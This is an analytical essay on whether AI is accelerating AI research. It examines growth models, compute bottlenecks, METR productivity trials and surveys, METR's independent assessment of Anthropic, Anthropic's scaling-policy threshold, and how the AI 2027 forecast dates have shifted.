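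Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for progress to accelerate indefinitely. If only efficiency improves, automated researchers finish their own tasks quickly and then wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of automated work doesn't grow. Each has its own version of a/b, and both ratios must exceed one. Tadepalli estimates them at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

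To estimate capability, he uses METR's finding that the 50% time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. He argues that using 80% success instead would make no difference, because the two horizons have grown at the same rate. But in OpenAI's figures on real research work, the 80% horizon appears to have grown more slowly. With the 19-month doubling time estimated above for 80% success, his capability ratio would fall from 3.45 to about 0.8, and the acceleration would eventually stop. With the five-month doubling time for 50% success, the ratio would be about 3. The 19-month figure is uncertain, but it shows that his large margin on capability depends on automated researchers being useful even when they fail half the time.

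When Tadepalli varied all his inputs across their plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving had by far the largest effect. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

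### Whether researchers can do without chips

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run automated researchers but leaves out the chips they need for experiments. The effect of a shortage of chips for experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by designing them better or choosing them more carefully, but if it is below one, adding more of either input soon achieves almost nothing without more of the other.

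Suppose that researchers and experiments are equally important and that both start at 1, producing one unit of research. With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula is:

research = 2 / (1/researchers + 1/experiments)

Ten times as many researchers, with no more experiments, raise output to 1.8 times its original level. A million times as many raise it to almost 2 times, and no number of researchers can raise it above that. If the elasticity is 2 instead, ten times as many researchers raise output to 4.3 times its original level, and a million times as many raise it to about 250,000 times.

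In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if the elasticity is above one, the growth law's condition for an explosion is still that a exceeds b. If the elasticity is below one, b has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers could cause an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

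If the elasticity is exactly one, only the part of research effort that comes from thinking counts towards the feedback. Forethought uses an elasticity of one in its model of technology in general and puts the share of thinking at 70%, based on labour's share of spending in ordinary research and development. The ratio a/b would then have to exceed about 1.4, and of the central estimates above, only Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is that high. AI companies spend much more heavily on chips. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, a/b would have to exceed 3, which is well above all the central estimates.

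Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, computing power is probably a good substitute for researchers. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for an explosion.

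But a company that wants to improve its largest models may need to run experiments at nearly the same scale, and those models have grown faster than computing power has become cheaper. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, counting near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

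The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. They based that ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development that year went on experiments and other work outside final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the −0.10 estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years.

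Automated researchers might also get more out of each experiment. People already test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, and an AI that could do this more reliably would need fewer large experiments. This works only if results at small scale predict results at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that many past improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If the number of chips were fixed, even excellent new algorithms might therefore have little effect. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller runs.

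In practice, the supply of chips is still growing quickly. As long as that continues, a shortage of experiments would slow the feedback without stopping progress. The shortage becomes a much stronger objection if spending on chips levels off around 2030.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers:

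(returns to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms)

If the product exceeds one, progress accelerates without extra staff or chips. The returns to research are again the ratio a/b, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use Epoch AI's data, in which multiplying training computing power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's ECI score, and assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the same factor adds as many points. The product therefore exceeds one if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

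Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with reported productivity gains. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

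The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because it is the staff's own estimate. People's work is also only one input to research, so making them four times as productive increases total research output less than fourfold. Overestimating the productivity gain and assuming that output rises by the same amount both make the feedback look stronger than it is.

Other errors could go the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the staff's 9% would be enough. A twofold productivity gain would give only about 4% per point, which is still too low. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent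 figure would be about 17%, above even the 15% threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the feedback was too weak on average from early 2025 than that it was still too weak in September 2026.

In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists, had called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

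A short acceleration seems more likely than a long one if AI is good at only some kinds of research. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, mostly where results are easy to check.

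A METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model gives some support to that view. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about what thousands of agents could do across a whole company. They suggest, though, that the agents of mid-2026 were better at finding easy gains than at replacing the people who find difficult ones.

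### Learning without practice

A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might still fall short of superintelligence. Reed argues that an AI can become good only at what it has practised, and that an AI company's data centre offers little practice in anything besides programming, mathematics and AI research. A system that improved itself there would get higher scores on tests without getting better at running a company or designing a drone for the war in Ukraine.

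Reed argues that the usual answer, that AI will learn to do more with less data, fails for most jobs because the relevant data doesn't exist. Even an AI that learns a thousand times more efficiently gains nothing if it has no examples to learn from. The internet contains an enormous amount of actual computer code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training an AI on these to teaching it chess from commentary instead of games.

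Simulated practice might fill the gap, but someone has to check that the simulation is realistic. Reed points out that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. He also argues, more tentatively, that some information can't be simulated because it doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers will like a product until they can buy it.

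The best reply is that AI researchers don't need to teach a system every job in advance if they can build one that learns new jobs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues also think narrow progress is more likely than broad in the near term. But they suggest that a system working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover how to learn efficiently while in use, and so turn narrow progress into broad progress. Reed doubts that automated researchers could recognise such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

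His doubt seems too strong. A company could test a learning method on subjects it had kept out of the training data, such as an obscure language or an unfamiliar game, and measure how quickly the system learned them. Success would be good evidence that the method works on new problems, but weaker evidence that it works on problems where feedback takes years, such as running a hospital.

AI companies already have contact with the outside world through hundreds of millions of users, and many copies of one system could practise a job at the same time and pool what they learned. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and that companies could get the data by putting AI to work throughout the economy, or by building their own factories and recording the workers. His argument is about how long this would take. If a company automated AI research in 2028 and then needed five years of practice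 in the world, superintelligence would arrive in 2033, too late for the strict business timescale but well within the loose one.

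## Measurements of how far AI already speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI was not yet speeding up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They had to rely on a guess by Anthropic's staff that AI had made them about four times as productive. Other measurements come from METR, which has timed programmers in randomised trials and surveyed technical workers, and from AI companies, which publish figures about their own research. In autumn 2026 METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

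These methods measure different things. The trials measured how long programming tasks took, the surveys relied on people's own estimates of how much more they achieved, and the investigation at Anthropic measured how quickly the company's models were improving. A large gain in programming speed can mean a much smaller gain in research speed. If programming takes up half the time in a research project and AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

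### Controlled trials

METR ran its best-known trial in early 2025 with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each developer listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that most chose the programming tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

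One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared using a language model to pressing a button that has a 1% chance of solving everything. He found this more fun than doing the work by hand, so he understood why people kept doing it. He also blamed distraction by social media.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than any survey, because each developer worked both with AI and without it. But the developers already knew the code very well, which is probably when an assistant helps least. The models are also old, with far shorter time horizons than the leading models of 2026.

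In February 2026, METR published results from a later trial that used AI tools from late 2025 (METR 2026). The participants included some of the original developers and new recruits. The last column of the table below shows the change in time as a change in speed.

| Trial | Time per task with AI | 95% interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more | 0.84 times |
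| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 times |

Both later intervals include zero, so the trial alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks late-2025 AI probably sped up open-source developers, and that the gain could be much larger for people and tasks not in the trial.

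Developers who rely heavily on AI have good reason to stay out of the trial, or to hold back the tasks where AI helps them most, because they might have to do the work without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would shorten six of them by 10% and four by 70%. AI would save 34% of the time overall, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%. The problem gets worse as AI improves, so these trials are least informative about the most capable tools.

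Time per task is also a poor measure for people who supervise several AI agents at once, because they might spend longer on each task and still finish more in a day. None of the trials took place inside an AI company, where staff have better models and far more computing power than open-source volunteers.

### What workers report

Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026, and its *Featured Research* page reports a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work from using AI. The questionnaire, which METR (2026) published in May, asked about the increase in three ways. For one of these, respondents also estimated the figure for March 2025 and predicted it for March 2027, and they expected it to keep growing.

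Asking people how much AI increases the value of their work is better than asking how much it speeds them up, because they also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher who uses AI to make twenty charts instead of two has not done ten times as much useful work.

METR doubts the size of the reported gain because developers in its own early 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. They thought AI had cut their time by a fifth when it had added a fifth. If the survey's respondents overestimated by as much, the true gain would be between 0.9 and 1.3 times, so there may be no gain at all. Nobody knows whether the error stayed that large as the tools improved.

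Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have had more basic problems. The company used one in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

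The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview drew similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic either say the survey was low-effort, if it was, or leave such figures out of future system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks.

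### What the companies count

Companies also have records of output, which don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) worked out what eight times more code might mean for research. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived. A standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, then gives:

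research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times as much code and no more of anything else, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa tried other formulas and got between 2.75 and 2.91. When he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range fell to 2.33 to 2.66. His figures would be higher if AI also helped with work other than coding.

All of them assume that a line of new code is worth about as much as a line of old code. Kwa lists reasons to doubt this, starting with verbosity. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold and output only doubles. If it uses four times as many, output rises by 1.4 times, the low end of what METR's survey respondents reported. Only Anthropic could check this against its own code.

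In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work qualified. Errors in those judgements could have substantially changed the reported share, but only very large errors could explain the whole rise.

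Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, with people doing everything else at their old pace, the research would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do their remaining work about one and a half times as fast as before. Most of the benefit could therefore come from AI helping people with work that they lead themselves.

Extrapolations of the share are unreliable. TheZvi quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If February's share is assumed to be 1%, a straight line through the two published figures reaches half of all the work in February 2027 and all of it a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same figures reaches half in October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Two points aren't enough to determine which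 curve is right, and the last tenth of the work may be far harder to automate than the first.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it. OpenAI also made the measurements itself. Its published data suggest that the system is rather unreliable, since its agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours in October. However, those data include vague and impossible requests, while the definition covers only well-defined tasks.

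In November OpenAI reportedly rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model earned that rating if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", meant fully automated AI research. Because these ratings are judgements about risk, a cautious company might assign one before it was sure that the model qualified.

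### Two attempts at open-ended research

Much of the disagreement is about what remains for people to do once AI handles the programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

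Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, METR got a similar result in November when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. In both studies, the models could do a lot of technical work but didn't produce anything an expert would accept as research.

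Kirgis and colleagues' result is compatible with a large speed-up. An agent that can build an experiment in a day greatly helps a researcher who knows which experiment to run but used to spend three weeks building it. It is much less useful to a company that wants to replace the researcher. The result is therefore stronger evidence against research being fully automated in mid-2026 than against AI having sped it up.

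### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best-informed estimate of the overall effect is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to the account that TheZvi quotes, Anthropic supplied:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of how efficient its algorithms had become and how much computing power each kind of training used
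- headcount, and which staff had contributed which advances
- code output, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with important staff

Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies only to tasks with clear instructions and checkable results.

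The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online digest of the system card for Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic applies Epoch's statistical method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests connect the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI points aren't directly comparable to points on Epoch's index.

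Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the earlier models' scores and another to the later ones, then dividing the later slope by the earlier. METR's figure for this ratio is 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with the break at October 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic estimated the trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year. If the earlier slope was close to that, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen by about 26 points a year since October 2025, with a range of about 20 to 38.

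A faster-rising index could still overstate real progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest. METR also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But 1.9 could be too low for the coming year if Anthropic automates more of its research.

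### Why unreleased models mattered

Before November, the evidence for acceleration relied heavily on a single model, Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released afterwards, was only one point above the line. In spring, Todd warned that Mythos might be a fluke and that one data point should barely change estimates of the trend.

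A single jump and a lasting acceleration look the same at first. After a single jump, later models would stay about six points above the old line. If the rate of progress had nearly doubled, the gap would widen by about another 12 points a year. Telling which happened therefore requires looking at models built well after Mythos, and the most capable of those had not been released.

METR was able to include three of the newer models in its estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. With these models, METR's estimate of the speed-up rose to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 times given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The change was small, but on TheZvi's reading the new models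 made it very hard to keep arguing that Mythos was a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

The public record shows much less acceleration. The highest score on Epoch's own index rose from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra with no obvious change of pace. The acceleration may not yet have reached released models. Or Anthropic, which had trailed OpenAI on some measures, may have been partly catching up, which can be faster than making new advances. METR examined only Anthropic, so its report doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google sped up too.

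### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more chips every year, but it already did so before October 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR also considered a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a major research breakthrough. METR thought any of these might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but did not think they could explain why it lasted.

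Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR found no highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, although it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This fits what Kirgis and colleagues found. By October 2026, AI had apparently doubled the pace at Anthropic without being able to do the most important research by itself.

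The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal internal Slack polls, people using the best unreleased model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. The 2025 trial gives a third reason for doubt, but an error as large as the one it found would only lower 12 to about 8, so people could be overestimating considerably and still be working much faster.

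### From twelvefold to twofold

Researchers would in fact have to work much more than twice as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Better models come from more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power goes on contributing as much as before, algorithms have to contribute three times as much for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.
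2. Finding better algorithms takes both people's work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers have to speed up by the square of that number, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it might have to be about 10 times.

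She points out that making researchers ten times faster is more useful than hiring ten times as many, because a researcher who does ten days' work in one day doesn't need to brief nine colleagues or arrange meetings with them.

Her result is close to the twelvefold self-reports, but the match only mildly supports either figure. Cotra considers a substantially higher or lower number plausible. If the true acceleration was 1.3 times, at the bottom of METR's range, the same reasoning would require algorithms to contribute 1.6 times as much and researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast at the start. That speed is close to Kwa's estimates from the code data, so accepting it would not require believing the Slack polls.

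The second step depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, which is unsettled. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research output could at most double, so a two- or threefold gain in algorithms would be impossible or nearly so. If METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, either researchers can substitute for experiments better than that, or AI is helping them learn more from each experiment.

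METR looked for such limits directly and saw no convincing evidence that algorithms, training computing power, experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. METR was much better placed to judge than Whitfill and Wu, who studied the same problem from outside the companies. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its conclusion. The conclusion also covers only a year, which is short compared with even the strict business timescale.

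The consequences depend largely on whether the pace keeps rising. If Anthropic continued at twice its old rate, the ten years to December 2036 would bring as much progress as 20 years at the old rate. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. The 1.9 figure doesn't show whether the pace is still rising, because it comes from fitting one slope to the whole period since October 2025. The rise in self-reported productivity from about 6 times to 12 suggests that it is, but self-reports are the least reliable evidence in the report.

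### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that was not already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted material concerns why METR attributes the acceleration to AI and why it saw no major bottlenecks, the two findings that matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

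METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly where the gaps are, but METR accepts that they must still trust its judgement about the evidence more than would be ideal.

Even people who have seen the unpublished evidence disagree about it. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Publishing all the evidence would make the conclusions easier to check, but might not settle them.

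There are reasons to suspect bias. Anthropic invited METR in, decided what the public could read, and sold its shares on the stock market two weeks after the report came out. Its plan for investors depends on AI speeding up its research, so the main finding was good for business. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it could lose.

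However, according to TheZvi, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result. OpenAI and Google would also have reason to challenge a rival's exaggerated claims, though they couldn't check the redacted evidence either.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied on the day of publication. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase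 the risks that worried METR.

His argument is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for the overall size of AI's contribution, which governments would find useful and rivals could not easily copy. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters especially because Anthropic has made a commitment that depends on it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing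 power or other inputs.

80,000 Hours describes this as two years of progress in one year. By the time Anthropic reaches that pace, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had not reached the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its estimates of the speed-up then rose quickly, from at least 1.5 times in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in the later Haiku 5.5 card. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

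In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed about the threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

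The AECI can't settle the matter, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2. The answer also depends on how one reads the policy:

- **The baseline.** The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If an earlier period was 20% faster than the one METR used, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.
- **AI's share.** If AI has to produce the whole doubling by itself, METR's 80% estimate leaves Anthropic slightly short, at about 1.8 times. If "plausibly" due to AI is enough, it qualifies.
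- **The kind of progress.** The policy covers overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster.
- **Expectation.** Anthropic doesn't have to observe a doubling. Expecting one is enough.

The last point favours Cotra. If a company estimates its speed-up at 1.7 times, sees the figure rising and tells investors it may reach the threshold imminently, it seems to expect a doubling, even if it hasn't measured one. Anthropic's August position was easier to defend, because the company then had less data from the models that later raised the estimate.

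The dispute also shows that the threshold, which is meant to give early warning, is hard to measure in time. The best investigation so far took 11 weeks and could only place the speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At twice the old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in 11 weeks as it used to make in about five months. A company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold will therefore be well past it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after 5 November, including where it stands under the policy and what it is doing to strengthen security.

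## Scenario forecasts and how their dates have moved

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the *AI 2027* forecasters wrote that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. Less than a year earlier, they had been giving dates in the 2030s. A scenario forecast like theirs combines trends, growth models and productivity measurements into one sequence of dated events, so a change in any of these inputs can move every later date.

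### How AI 2027 reached its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and others, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the prose. In the story, as Alexander summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Along the way China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they keep racing.

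The dates come from numerical supplements that the team published with the story. The team assigned each milestone a speed-up, which is how many times faster AI software improves than it would if people did the research without AI. The speed-up is 5 for a superhuman coder (much the same idea as the later automated coder), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 for superintelligence.

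The forecasters then estimated how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, and divided that time by the speed-up. The human times in the table below are round numbers chosen only to show the method, and the speed-up is assumed to grow exponentially during each step.

| Step | People alone | Speed-up during the step | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
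| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 20 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 100 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

Research that would take humans more than a century takes less than a year, but this depends on the size of the speed-ups. If each were a fifth as large, the same research would take over four years.

Alexander defends *AI 2027* against the objection that experiments need chips by arguing that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and the supply of chips stopped growing, overall progress would still be five times as fast. This holds only if algorithms can improve ten times as fast without more experiments, which is the point in dispute.

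A story with this many details is unlikely to be right about all of them. Five independent events that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all happening. But much of the story could be wrong without affecting the date, since superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 whether or not China stole anything.

### The date in the story and the dates its authors believed

Even in April 2025, most of the authors expected events to take longer than they do in the story. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five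 chance that events move at least that fast.

A forecast's most likely year can easily come before its median, because a project can run decades late but can't finish before today. Newspapers that compared the scenario's date with the forecasters' later medians therefore exaggerated the change. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the forecasters complained that articles in The Guardian and elsewhere contained "substantial errors". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and had since lengthened a little more.

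The main revisions were:

| When | Milestone and date | What moved it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | The Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 models |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: about 2031. Superintelligence: about 2034 | A new model with smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
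| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) | Little change, but new methods using coding productivity and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027. Top-expert-dominating AI: 35–65% before 2028 | METR's investigation of Anthropic |

The rows do not form a single series, because the milestone changes. Only the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher have dates in two consecutive revisions. The date for the automated coder moved earlier by between several months and about two and a half years, and the date for the superhuman AI researcher moved earlier by one to three years.

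The AI Futures Project revised its forecast in December 2025 more because it had rebuilt its model than because of new events. It found that the new model forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

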